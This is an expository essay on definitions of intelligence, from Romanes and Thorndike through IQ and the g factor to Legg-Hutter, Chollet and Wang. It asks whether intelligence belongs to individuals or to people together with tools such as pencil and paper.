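# What intelligence is, and whether it belongs to individuals or to people together with their tools

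## What is being asked

Most short definitions describe intelligence as the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Since the naturalist George Romanes defined it in 1882, writers on the subject have mostly assumed that this ability belongs to a single creature or, more recently, a single computer program. People have long handled hard problems by splitting the mental work into steps and passing some of the steps to paper, instruments and one another (decomposed cognition, for short). Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that in such cases the intelligence belongs to the people and their tools together.

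Long multiplication is a stock example in this literature. Someone who tries to work out 4,738 × 6,254 in their head will probably fail. With pencil and paper, the same person can do it in a few minutes by writing one row for each digit of 6,254 and adding the rows. For the first row, 4 × 8 is 32, so they write 2 and carry 3. Then 4 × 3 is 12, and the carried 3 makes 15, so they write 5 and carry 1. Continuing gives 18,952. The other digits give 23,690, 9,476 and 28,428, each shifted one place further left, and the four rows add up to 29,631,452. This takes sixteen single-digit products and a string of small additions, or ten keystrokes on a calculator.

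It is a fairly safe inference that most people would fail to multiply 4,738 by 6,254 in their heads. In *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic* (2016), Han, Yang and colleagues gave easier problems to 48 young adults, most of them students at a Taiwanese university, with no time limit. The participants got 91.7% right when they multiplied a two-digit number by a single digit, 72.7% when they multiplied a four-digit number by a single digit, and 59.6% when they multiplied two two-digit numbers. The study didn't include four-by-four-digit problems, but these take many more steps. Han, Yang and colleagues count at least five steps in a two-by-two-digit problem (four products and a sum), and the same method gives at least seventeen for 4,738 × 6,254.

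People seem to run short of memory. Accuracy in the experiment correlated (0.615) with skill at a separate task, in which people held several digits in mind and kept changing them by small additions and subtractions. In a second experiment, Han and colleagues found a similar correlation (0.472) with a task that involved no numbers, only keeping track of moving dots. So someone who fails to multiply in their head may still know how to multiply. Paper makes up for the shortage of memory. *The bounds of cognition*, by the philosophers Adams and Aizawa (2001), describes how this works for a smaller sum, where people can keep the columns straight by eye, write the carried digit above its column, and not have to remember how far they have got.

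### What is intelligent in each case

The obvious answer is that the intelligence belongs to the person, whether they calculate in their head, on paper or with a calculator. This answer requires distinguishing intelligence from success, because picking up a pencil takes the same person from likely failure to near-certain success without making them any cleverer. Adams and Aizawa think this is common sense. The brain has fairly fixed capacities, and tools let people work around the limits. The answer is less convincing for the calculator, because a correct total gives very little evidence about the person who pressed the keys.

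Another answer is the person and the paper together. The philosopher Magnus (2007), in *Distributed Cognition and the Task of Science*, admits that he cannot work out 372 × 821 without pencil and paper. He concludes that the multiplication is done not in his head but by a system of Magnus, pencil and paper. This commits him to a performer that exists only while he sits writing. Magnus gets his single-digit products from a table he memorised at school, and he invites the reader to imagine that the table is instead on a sheet in front of him, and then that a list of instructions for the method is too. Each change moves a little more of the work out of his head, and no step is obviously the one at which the person stops being the multiplier. Using a calculator would move even more of the work out of his head.

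If intelligence required only right answers, a cheap calculator would itself be intelligent, and would surpass every human being at arithmetic. Anyone who finds that absurd has to explain what else intelligence requires. Adams and Aizawa make the related point that if behaviour alone determined what counts as thinking, a gigantic look-up table with an answer stored for every question might qualify.

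The person at the desk also relies on methods they did not invent. Without numerals and the technique of working in columns, the problem would be hard even with plenty of paper. By that reasoning, much of the credit goes to a culture, most of whose contributors are dead. Anyone who accepts this must then explain in what sense a culture can be intelligent when it has no single mind to do the understanding.

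### Definition, bearer and measure

The question "what is intelligent here?" is difficult partly because it combines three questions. The first is what intelligence is. The second is whether it belongs to an individual, an individual with tools, or a group. The third is which test would show how much intelligence that individual or group has.

People can agree on what intelligence is and still disagree about what has it. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is what a thing would do in the right conditions, as a fragile glass would break if someone struck it. According to Barack and Jaegle, the standard view in psychology and AI research also concerns a capacity to perform tasks. The standard view assumes that individuals have this capacity, but Barack and Jaegle disagree. They argue that an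 agent generally won't keep performing successfully if its surroundings are free to vary, so the disposition belongs to the agent together with its context. They call this thesis extended intelligence.

A test can measure unaided ability, which is what an individual can do without outside tools or helpers, or equipped performance, which is what the individual achieves with the tools and helpers normally at hand. Most people would almost always fail to multiply 4,738 by 6,254 in their heads but almost always succeed with a calculator. Both measures are useful, but neither settles whether intelligence belongs to the individual or to the individual together with those tools and helpers. A teacher who bans calculators from an exam may only want to know what the pupils can do without them, and an employer who allows them can still believe that intelligence is entirely inside people's heads.

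The line between the two measures is also less clear than it looks. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) uses the name "Naked Mind" for the package of mental resources that a person can bring to a task anywhere, and grants that this package is of interest in its own right. But fingers are always available for counting, and Clark and Chalmers recall the old picture of the engineer whoIs never without a slide rule on his belt, which raises the question of whether the slide rule belongs in the package too. Even a person in an empty room still has the multiplication table they memorised, which began as marks on a page. "Unaided" therefore has to mean that the tester has removed a specific list of things, and a score means little without that list.

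The three questions are distinct, but the answer to one can strongly affect the answer to another. If intelligence is success at tasks, as Barack and Jaegle hold, then the person with paper is a strong candidate for the bearer of intelligence, because the two succeed together and neither does alone. If intelligence is instead a certain kind of inner process, thinking in the strict sense, then their joint success proves little, and we have to find out where the thinking happens. A fair amount of the disagreement about bearers may result from this choice of definition.

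### Causing good thinking and being part of it

A pencil might help a person think, or it might be part of the thinking. The philosopher Shapiro, reviewing Adams and Aizawa's work, illustrates the difference with water and a shovel. Oxygen is part of water. A shovel helps a person dig, and may be necessary for some holes, but that does not mean the digger's muscles extend into the shovel.

Clark and Chalmers argue that pencil and paper can be part of a person's thinking. While someone works out a sum, they act on the paper and the paper affects what they do next. Taking it away makes them less competent, just as removing part of their brain would. Clark and Chalmers also propose a rule of thumb that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. Holding a carried 3 in the head is plainly remembering, so by this rule, keeping it written above the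 column arguably is too.

Adams and Aizawa object to the step from "connected with" to "part of", which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. Their counterexample in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head* is the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip bends with the temperature of the room and in turn controls the air conditioner, so the connection runs both ways, yet the bending does not spread into the room. Elsewhere they made the point with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Andy Clark repeats the joke at the start of his reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*.

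The objection is logically sound. A causal connection, however close, does not by itself make one thing part of another, and performance also drops without the shovel. But this does not show that the pencil is only an aid, because Clark and Chalmers also have their rule of thumb, which Adams and Aizawa accept. Adams and Aizawa agree that thinking is not confined to the skull in principle, and they point out that some spiders digest their prey outside their own bodies, so a biological process can cross the skin. They say thinking could have done the same, but in fact it stays inside the body, as the contraction of a muscle does. The two sides disagree about whether marks on paper work as the brain's own memory does and, more fundamentally, about what makes any process a case of thinking.

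The dispute over whether thought extends beyond the head is about more than the meaning of a word only if the processes in the head and those on paper are alike, or unlike, in some way that explains what people can and cannot do. Clark and Chalmers argue that it is more than verbal because treating thought as extended changes how scientists study it. That defence is weak as it stands. Adams and Aizawa reply that if researchers decided to use "cognitive" to mean "to do with birds", their methods would also change dramatically, but nobody would have discovered anything about thinking.

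The dispute is also, strictly, about thinking, and its answer may not carry over to intelligence. Adams and Aizawa accept that a gardener and her lopping shears form a single system for cutting branches, but not that her muscles extend into the blades. Similarly, one could hold that all the thinking in a long multiplication happens in the brain, but that the ability to get 29,631,452 belongs to the person and the paper together. Whether that ability counts as intelligence is then, again, a question of definition.

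### The positions

The first position is that intelligence belongs to the individual. On this position, tools help the mind but don't become parts of it, and the mind stays inside the individual, which is known as the embedded view. The second position is that intelligence belongs to a human-tool system, meaning one or more people and the tools they think with, counted as one unit. Clark and Chalmers similarly count the notebook of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, as part of his mind. The third position is that intelligence belongs to groups and cultures. Its supporters can point to the navy navigation team that Magnus describes from Edwin Hutchins's work, in which sailors take bearings for a computation they do not fully understand. Extended intelligence, in Barack and Jaegle's sense, includes cases from both the second and third positions, because an agent's context can include other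 agents and a language as well as a pencil.

For AI, the answer affects whether we credit a success to the model alone or to the model together with its harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and repeated attempts. It also bears on I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in capability once machines can design better machines. Good treated such design as the work of a single clever designer, but the ability may instead belong to many people and their tools together.

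## Definitions of intelligence from Romanes to the IQ test

In *Animal Intelligence*, Romanes (1882) wanted to know which animals have minds. Most of the book consists of reports of clever behaviour, many from friends and correspondents. In the introduction, he first sets out what behaviour counts as evidence of a mind, then defines intelligence.

Romanes starts from the fact that people know their own thoughts directly but have to infer everyone else's from behaviour, whether a neighbour's or a dog's. He argues that behaviour suggests a mind only if it comes from a living organism and looks like conscious choice, and the flow of a river meets neither condition.

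However, it isn't enough for a movement to look like a choice. Romanes gives the example of a man whose broken back has cut the nerves between his brain and his legs. If someone tickles his feet, they pull away, although he feels nothing. The spinal cord produces this purposeful-looking movement without the brain. Romanes calls it reflex action, and compares it to a machine that always does the same thing when an operator touches the same spring.

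Romanes therefore needs a way to tell mind from reflex. His test is whether the organism learns from its own experience to make new adjustments or change old ones. He argues that inheritance can't have provided for these changes in advance, because they happen within one animal's lifetime, so an animal that makes them is not just acting by reflex. A dog that eats meat when it is hungry might be acting only by reflex, but if it has learned from a series of lessons to wait for a spoken signal, Romanes thinks we have the same kind of evidence for its mind as we have for another person's.

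The argument has a gap, because an animal could inherit an unconscious mechanism for learning. Romanes half admits this, and calls the test the best available, though imperfect. He treats learning as good evidence of a mind, but accepts that an animal that doesn't learn may still have some dim consciousness.

Romanes ends by defining reflex, instinct and reason. A reflex is an inherited response with no mental element. An instinct is a reflex with consciousness added. It comes before individual experience, all members of the species perform it in much the same way, and the animal need not know what it is for. "Reason or intelligence" is the faculty involved in "the intentional adaptation of means to ends". He adds that it implies conscious knowledge of how the means relate to the end, and that it can deal with circumstances new to both the individual and the species. He treats the two words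 as names for one faculty, but prefers "intelligence" for its lower degrees because it would sound odd to call an oyster rational.

### Following a procedure without understanding it

The definition of reason mentions the individual only when it allows for circumstances new to the individual's experience. Its main clause would cover anything that knowingly fitted means to ends. The restriction to individuals comes mostly from the rest of the introduction, which requires a living organism that learns from its own experience and is conscious in the way that a "single isolated mind" is. Romanes doesn't argue for these requirements. He was comparing species, and the single animal is the obvious unit for that purpose. Even so, he gives all the credit to the dog in his example, which learned to wait because a trainer taught it.

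The definition is harder to apply to a person who follows written instructions. Suppose someone works out 4,738 × 6,254 using the sheet Magnus imagined, with its instructions and table of products, without knowing why each row moves one place to the left. They easily pass the test of mind, since they once learned to read and follow instructions. They also know that following the sheet will give them the answer, which is a relation between means and end, but they don't know why it will. Romanes's definition doesn't settle which kind of knowledge intelligence requires. If knowing that the method works is enough, this person is multiplying intelligently. If they have to know why it works, their intelligence shows mainly in deciding to use the sheet, and the rest of the intelligence belongs to whoever devised the method.

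The sheet works for any pair of whole numbers, including pairs that nobody has ever multiplied, so the person using it can cope with endless new problems while understanding very little. Romanes, by contrast, thought that an animal able to cope with new circumstances would know how its means led to its ends.

Romanes would not have called the sheet intelligent, because it isn't alive, and he seems to have thought that calculators weren't intelligent either. The psychologist James Sully had proposed that all intelligence is a combination of two general processes, differentiation and integration. Romanes replied in about 1891 in *Letter to Editor of Nineteenth Century in answer to Sully's criticisms*, which he apparently never published. He objected that both processes also occur outside intelligence, "even in a calculating machine", and assumed without giving a reason that the machine isn't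 intelligent.

In his *Encyclopædia Britannica* article "Intelligence in Animals" (1911), the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan points out the ambiguity in Romanes's definition. A chick soon learns to leave nasty-tasting caterpillars alone, but it is doubtful whether it consciously knows how avoiding them is related to avoiding the taste. Morgan calls the chick's intelligence perceptual, meaning that the sight of the caterpillar brings back the earlier experience and so changes what the chick does. Conceptual intelligence would require the chick to grasp the general idea of being good to eat, apart from any particular grub. Morgan thinks that a good deal of human behaviour is only perceptual. Someone who carries a 3 in arithmetic from habit, without thinking of tens or hundreds, is arguably using only perceptual intelligence too.

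There may also be no sharp line between following and understanding. In a later edition of *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan quotes an argument by L. T. Hobhouse to this effect. A horse learns to lift a latch, and we say it has merely found out what works. A man can explain how pressing the latch at one point lifts it at another, so we say he reasons. But a physicist might reply that the man understands nothing until he sees that the latch is a lever, and a metaphysician could make a similar complaint about the physicist. Morgan answers that the horse shows no sign of analysing the latch at all. This is a fair answer about horses, but it doesn't help with the person at the desk, who partly understands the method.

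### Morgan's canon and Thorndike's boxes

Morgan's best-known objection to interpretations like Romanes's is a rule that psychologists call Morgan's canon. In the same book, first published in 1894, Morgan says that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, calls this perhaps the most misrepresented statement in comparative psychology.

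Morgan bases his canon on evolution, not on a preference for simple explanations. Higher faculties evolved from lower ones, he argues, so a given species may not have reached the higher ones yet, and anyone who claims that it has must show this. He concedes that it often seems simpler to suppose that an animal thought the matter through, but replies that simplicity is no guarantee of truth, since direct creation is a simpler account of living things than evolution. He allows the higher explanation where there is independent evidence that the animal has the faculty. There is plenty of such evidence for human beings, so the canon doesn't count against crediting someone with understanding long multiplication, but it is still a good reason not to infer understanding from a correct answer alone.

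Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched the habit form. At first the dog ran up and down a low wall for three or four minutes at a time, pushing his head between the railings to look at the road. Once he happened to put his head under the latch, and the gate swung open. He needed about a dozen outings over nearly three weeks before he went straight to the right place. A passer-by who saw him do it then would probably have said that he knew what the latch was for.

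Changing the circumstances is a better way to test whether an animal knows how its means lead to its end. Morgan reports in the Encyclopædia Britannica that Alexander Hill taught a terrier to open a large box by lifting a latch, and always rewarded it with biscuit from his hand. When Hill put a warm chop bone inside the box and left the dog alone with it, the dog did not lift the latch straight away. A misprint would be a similar test for the person with the instruction sheet, because someone who understood the method would have a good chance of noticing it.

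Edward Thorndike turned this kind of doubt into an experimental programme. He reprinted his 1898 study in *Animal Intelligence* (1911), a title Romanes had already used. Thorndike thought collections of anecdotes were hopelessly biased. Dogs get lost hundreds of times and nobody reports it, but if one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, the story spreads at once.

Thorndike put hungry cats, one at a time, into wooden boxes about 20 inches long, with food in sight outside. The cat could open the door by a simple act such as clawing a wire loop, turning a button or pressing a lever. None of the cats had met these devices before. He timed each escape, then put the cat back and timed it again. Most of the twelve cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until something worked. In a box with a loop hanging near the door, cat 12 took 160 seconds to get out the first time, then 30, 90 and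 60 seconds. In the last four of its 24 trials it took between 6 and 8 seconds.

One of Thorndike's boxes had an ordinary thumb latch, because Romanes had emphasized cats that open latched doors. Romanes had about half a dozen reports of this, and had often watched his coachman's cat do it. He concluded that these cats understood how a door works, and imagined them reasoning that if a hand can do it, a paw can too. Thorndike tried eight cats in the latch box. All eight pressed the latch down while scrambling, five got out, and three eventually learned to go for the latch as soon as he put them in. Cats can therefore learn to open a latched door through accident and repetition, so Romanes's reports are no longer good evidence that they understand how the door works.

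Thorndike went further and claimed to show that his cats could not reason. He argued that if a cat had ever worked out one of the harder boxes, its escape time should have dropped suddenly and stayed low. Instead the times fell gradually, and two cats that had escaped from the latch box several times later failed to. In another box, he opened the door whenever the cat licked itself, and cats learned to lick themselves to get out too.

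The licking experiment is especially strong evidence of learning without reasoning, because licking had no natural connection with the door, so there was nothing for the cat to understand. The gradual improvement is weaker evidence. In one box the string ran outside, where the cat couldn't see it, so even an animal that could reason would have had to find the loop by trial. When a cat mastered an easy box after a single success, Thorndike credited the simplicity of the act, so quick learning in those boxes could not have counted as evidence of reasoning. His experiments show that cats can learn to escape without reasoning, but not that they never reason.

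Romanes's test of mind still holds up fairly well. Tony and the cats that learned to escape changed their behaviour through their own experience, and Morgan reserved the word "intelligence" for that ability. Romanes's mistake was to infer from successful learning that an animal consciously knew how the means produced the end. Both an animal and a person following an instruction sheet can learn what works without learning why.

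Neither critic questioned the assumption that intelligence belongs to the individual. Thorndike's method relied on this assumption, since each cat was alone in a closed box. He considered it a strength that the experimenter could not influence the animal.

### From boxes to IQ

Thorndike suggested that anyone who thought their own cat or dog unusually clever should time it in the same kind of box and compare it with his animals. Psychologists soon began comparing children in a similar way. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) describes Alfred Binet's test of 1905 as the first to resemble a modern IQ test. It was a set of short, varied tasks meant to identify children who were far enough behind to need special education. Binet and his collaborator Théodore Simon thought that judgement was the core of intelligence, and that the essential activities of intelligence were to judge, comprehend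 and reason well.

Binet's approach led to the idea of mental age, the age at which a typical child performs as well as the child being tested. William Stern divided mental age by actual age, and Lewis Terman, who published a revised American version of the test in 1916, multiplied the result by 100. An eight-year-old who performs like a typical ten-year-old has an IQ of 125 by this method. Modern tests instead compare people with others their age, on a scale where the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

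Cave is mainly interested in how people have used the concept of intelligence. He traces the idea that superior minds have a right to rule from Aristotle through European colonialism to Francis Galton, who coined the term "eugenics". Terman, a eugenicist, predicted that testing would reveal very large racial differences in general intelligence. The Princeton psychologist Carl Brigham used test results from US Army recruits to rank supposed races in a 1923 book. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws.

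This history may help to explain why it seemed so natural to look for intelligence in the individual. People who wanted to rank others by inborn worth needed a quantity that belonged to each person. A measure of how well people did with good schools, books and instruments would have been much less useful for that. The history doesn't refute the science of general intelligence, on which Cave takes no side.

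David Wechsler, whose first test for adults came out in 1939, defined intelligence as an "aggregate or global capacity of the individual" to act with purpose, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. People deal with their environment largely by using tools, but in the arithmetic part of Wechsler's test they hear each problem and have to solve it in their heads, without pencil or paper. Han and colleagues' experiments on mental multiplication suggest that this makes it partly a test of memory.

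Other parts of the test do allow tools. In one, the examiner hands over a pencil and a printed key that pairs digits with symbols, and the person fills in as many symbols as they can before time runs out, looking at the key whenever they like. The rule seems to be that everyone gets the same aids, and that nobody gets an aid that would replace the ability the examiner wants to measure. The examiner withholds paper during the arithmetic problems because it would reduce the demand on memory, but allows the key because people can still differ a lot in speed when they use it.

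The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted perhaps the best-known recent definition for a statement that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book on intelligence and social class in America. The statement's 52 signatories describe intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The last is close to Romanes's test of mind. They also distinguish this capability from book learning and test-taking skill. They seem to mean something a person could take into unfamiliar surroundings, much like the "Naked Mind" that Clark and Chalmers mention. On this definition, someone who gets 29,631,452 from an instruction sheet has shown very little, because the sheet takes the place of comprehension.

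### How g works

Charles Spearman found a way to study intelligence without first defining it. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he compared how pupils did in different school subjects and in simple tests of the senses. He measured the agreement by correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. At one school the correlations were all positive, ranging from 0.40, between music and telling musical pitches apart, to 0.83, between Classics and French. Spearman proposed that performance on every test depends on one general factor, which he called g, and on something specific to that test. Much of his data was ordinary schoolwork, so he didn't have to forbid any tools to get this result.

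Suppose many people take four tests, in vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and visual puzzles, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. If the scores are rescaled so that each test has a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely scores are spread), the total variance is 4. The task is to find the weighted sum of the four scores that spreads people out the most, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The four tests are interchangeable, so they get equal weights of ½.

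Each test's own variance adds ½ × ½ × 1, or 0.25, to the variance of the sum, for a total of 1 across the four tests. Each test also varies together with the other three, which adds twelve terms (every pair counts twice) of ½ × ½ × 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The weighted sum therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5%. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component, and researchers often use it as an estimate of g.

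The figure overstates how much the tests have in common. Even if the four tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for 25% of the variance. The component also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Factor analysis, which is closer to Spearman's approach, counts only what the tests share. In this example it finds a factor that correlates with each test at about 0.71 and accounts for 50% of the variance, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

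The factor g describes differences between test-takers. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no correlations and no g, even if they were all highly intelligent. The calculation does not depend on who or what took the tests, and researchers have since applied it to groups of people and to AI models.

### What g predicts, and what might explain it

Scores on g predict school results very well. In *Intelligence and educational achievement* (2007), Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between g at age 11 and overall exam results at 16. The scores predict job performance less well, and researchers disagree about how strong the relationship is. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51 in a 1998 review. Paul Sackett and colleagues put it at 0.31 in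 2022, arguing that earlier researchers had overcorrected for employers hiring only some applicants. One possible reason for the gap between school and work is that in an exam, as in an IQ test, each person works alone with a few permitted aids, which is not how most jobs work. Another is that supervisors' ratings measure job performance poorly.

Good prediction doesn't show that g is a cause. A consumer price index summarises thousands of prices and helps to predict wage claims, but it doesn't cause the prices to rise. Spearman believed that g was something real in the mind, and later compared it to a supply of mental energy. The same correlations can arise in at least two ways without any such thing.

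Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, proposed one of them in 1916. If the mind contained 1,000 small, independent elements and each test used a random 500 of them, any two tests would share about 250. That is half the elements each test uses, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. Four such tests would produce the worked example above, including the 62.5%, although none of the elements is a general ability. Only about 60 of the 1,000 elements would be used in all four tests, and only about one in all of ten tests. On this view, which psychologists call sampling theory, g reflects the overlap between tests.

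Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, mutualism, in 2006. In their model, abilities start out unrelated and then strengthen each other as they develop. A good vocabulary might help someone to reason, for example, and good reasoning might help them to work out what new words mean. In a much simplified version, each person has four independent starting abilities, and each ability ends up at its starting value plus 0.16 times the sum of the other three final values. The final abilities then correlate at about 0.5. As before, there is no general factor at the start, and the first component accounts for about 62.5% of the variance.

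So a single cause, overlapping elements and mutual help can all produce the same table of correlations, and we can't tell from the table which is right. Other evidence helps a little. Twin studies suggest that many of the same genes affect different mental abilities. We would expect this if g were a single cause, but also if mutualism were right, because a gene that improved one ability would indirectly improve the rest. Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) found support for mutualism when they tested about 800 people aged 14 to 25 twice. Those with better vocabularies at first gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better at first gained more vocabulary. The study was observational, so something else could have caused both gains.

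It is therefore safer to treat g as a summary of how people's abilities vary together than as a thing inside each person. If mutualism is right, abilities may help each other develop partly through tools. For example, someone who reasons well can follow harder books and will probably learn more words from them.

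## Definitions of intelligence written for machines

An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age. This comparison is little use for a machine, whose abilities may lie far outside the human range. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure that would apply to anything from a fly to a chatbot. They looked for what experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and receives information from them.

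Gottfredson's statement lists capacities such as reasoning and planning. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and don't require an agent to have any particular ones. They accept that a huge look-up table of answers, like the one Adams and Aizawa imagine, would be intelligent if it did well in enough environments.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

In the formal version, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two 50-cent coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. Rewards replace instructions because a machine might not understand instructions, much as a trainer uses food with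 a dog.

The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, or strictly a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
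- Σ means adding up the results for every environment in a set called E, which contains all those that a computer could simulate and that keep the total reward within 1.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

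This definition produces some sensible rankings. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards after each observation scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in every case, so Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The choice of reference computer can also change which of two agents scores higher, a problem for which Legg and Hutter admit they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which the weights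 would need some other justification.

### Where the agent ends

Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game with a K of 2 and a maze with a K of 5. (Real ones would be far more complex.) Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Someone with a poor memory scores 0.8 in the game but only 0.1 in the maze, because they keep forgetting which paths they have tried. The game contributes 0.2 and the maze about 0.003, for a total of 0.203.

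Suppose this person now has a notebook for drawing a map. If the notebook is part of the agent, writing in it is an internal event, like remembering. The agent's score in the maze then rises to 0.9, and if the notebook doesn't change the score in the game, the total rises to 0.228.

If the notebook is part of the environment, writing in it is an action and reading it is an observation. The agent is unchanged and still scores 0.1 in the plain maze. A maze with a notebook is a different environment, with its own K. If it took ten more bits to describe, its weight would be 1/32,768, and a score of 0.9 there would add about 0.00003. The agent's total already includes this term, because the sum covers every environment in E, including those with notebooks, so a notebook that counts as part of the environment can't make anyone more intelligent.

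Both descriptions fit the same person in the same maze, and someone must choose between them before the formula can give a number. Legg and Hutter say that their framework describes only the roles of agent and environment, and that the agent could be "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". Their definition could therefore apply to a person, a person with a notebook, or a whole laboratory, as long as someone could specify the inputs and outputs.

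The sum covers a single agent in many environments, so anything that counts as part of the agent must go with it into every one. This requirement is close to Clark and Chalmers's idea of a package of resources that a person can bring to any task. It arguably excludes a telescope bolted to the floor, but not a pocket notebook.

Legg and Hutter come closest to discussing the boundary between agent and environment when they ask where rewards come from. The pain of touching something hot arises inside a person, so perhaps rewards belong to the agent, but an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever and do nothing else. They conclude that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, but for convenience they put that system in the environment. They also remark that culture is naturally part of the agent's environment. They give no argument for this,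 though people who credit long multiplication partly to a culture would want one.

Notebooks matter little in the theory itself, because its ideal agent, which Hutter calls AIXI, never forgets. AIXI always chooses the action with the highest expected reward given everything that has happened so far, so a written record would be no use to it. Notebooks help only agents with limited memories, such as people.

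### Learning efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because its developers can use built-in knowledge or training data to give it as much skill as they like. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and could probably have learned many other things. A chess program may have no such ability. Chollet thinks the intelligence in that case belongs to the researchers, and the program is only its product.

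He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks require it to generalise. For each task, the score is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks, with more weight on the more valuable ones. Chollet measures prior knowledge, experience and generalisation difficulty against the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program that the system supplies in its starting state. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning, divided by the program's length. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program still missing when the system in its starting state is combined with the simplest program that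 performs perfectly during training.

A tool that is part of the system counts as prior knowledge in this formula. Suppose someone learning to multiply large numbers starts with 20% of the solution, gets the other 80% from lessons, and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. With skill and value both set to 1, the score is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.6. If Magnus's sheet of instructions, with its table of products, is part of the system from the beginning, prior knowledge might rise to 90%. Only 10% of the solution would then be missing, so the generalisation difficulty couldn't be more than 0.1. Even if the person needed no lessons, the score would be at most 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11.

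So the person with the sheet may multiply better than the person without it but count as much less intelligent. Counting the sheet as part of the agent lowers the score on Chollet's measure, although counting the notebook raised it on Legg and Hutter's. Chollet accepts the general principle that if two systems reach the same skill with the same experience, the one with less prior knowledge is more intelligent. If the person instead reads the sheet during the lessons, its information counts as experience, which is also in the denominator.

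A blank notebook, by contrast, contains nothing about multiplication, and Chollet's measure hardly penalises a system for material that is irrelevant to the task. If the notebook helps someone retain their lessons, they will need less repetition, and including it might well raise their score. Chollet thinks tests should control for knowledge about the world but not for general learning strategies, because he regards those as intelligence itself. He admits that the line between the two is partly subjective, and a book on how to study could fall on either side.

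Chollet's definition partly settles what has intelligence. Intelligence belongs to whatever produces a skill, never to the result, which he calls a "skill program". The instruction sheet is presumably a skill program, and the intelligence behind it belonged to whoever devised the method. But Chollet gives no rule for deciding where the learner begins and ends. It might be a person, a person with a blank notebook, or a team of programmers.

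Chollet advises listing everything that a test assumes its takers already know. He did this for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, from which the solver has to infer a rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each is unique, and Chollet kept some of them private, so a tool with stored answers should help little. The boundary between the solver and its tools therefore matters less for this test, though the test doesn't settle where that boundary is.

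*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, includes the objection that the everyday idea of intelligence is too sprawling to reduce to efficient learning, though that is surely one manifestation of it. Chollet might not disagree, since he says that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful for research.

### Coping without enough knowledge or time

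The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He means that an intelligent system has limited memory and processing power, and must respond in time to tasks that can arrive at any moment and be about anything. It can't rely on having a ready-made procedure, so it has to use its past experience to do the best it can.

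Wang treats fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence, calling it instinct in animals and computation in computers. By this definition, a calculator has no intelligence, however well it multiplies. Someone who knows long multiplication and has plenty of paper and time also needs little intelligence to multiply. Without paper, they would run short of memory and have to find a way to cope. So a tool can reduce the need for intelligence by supplying a resource the person would otherwise lack.

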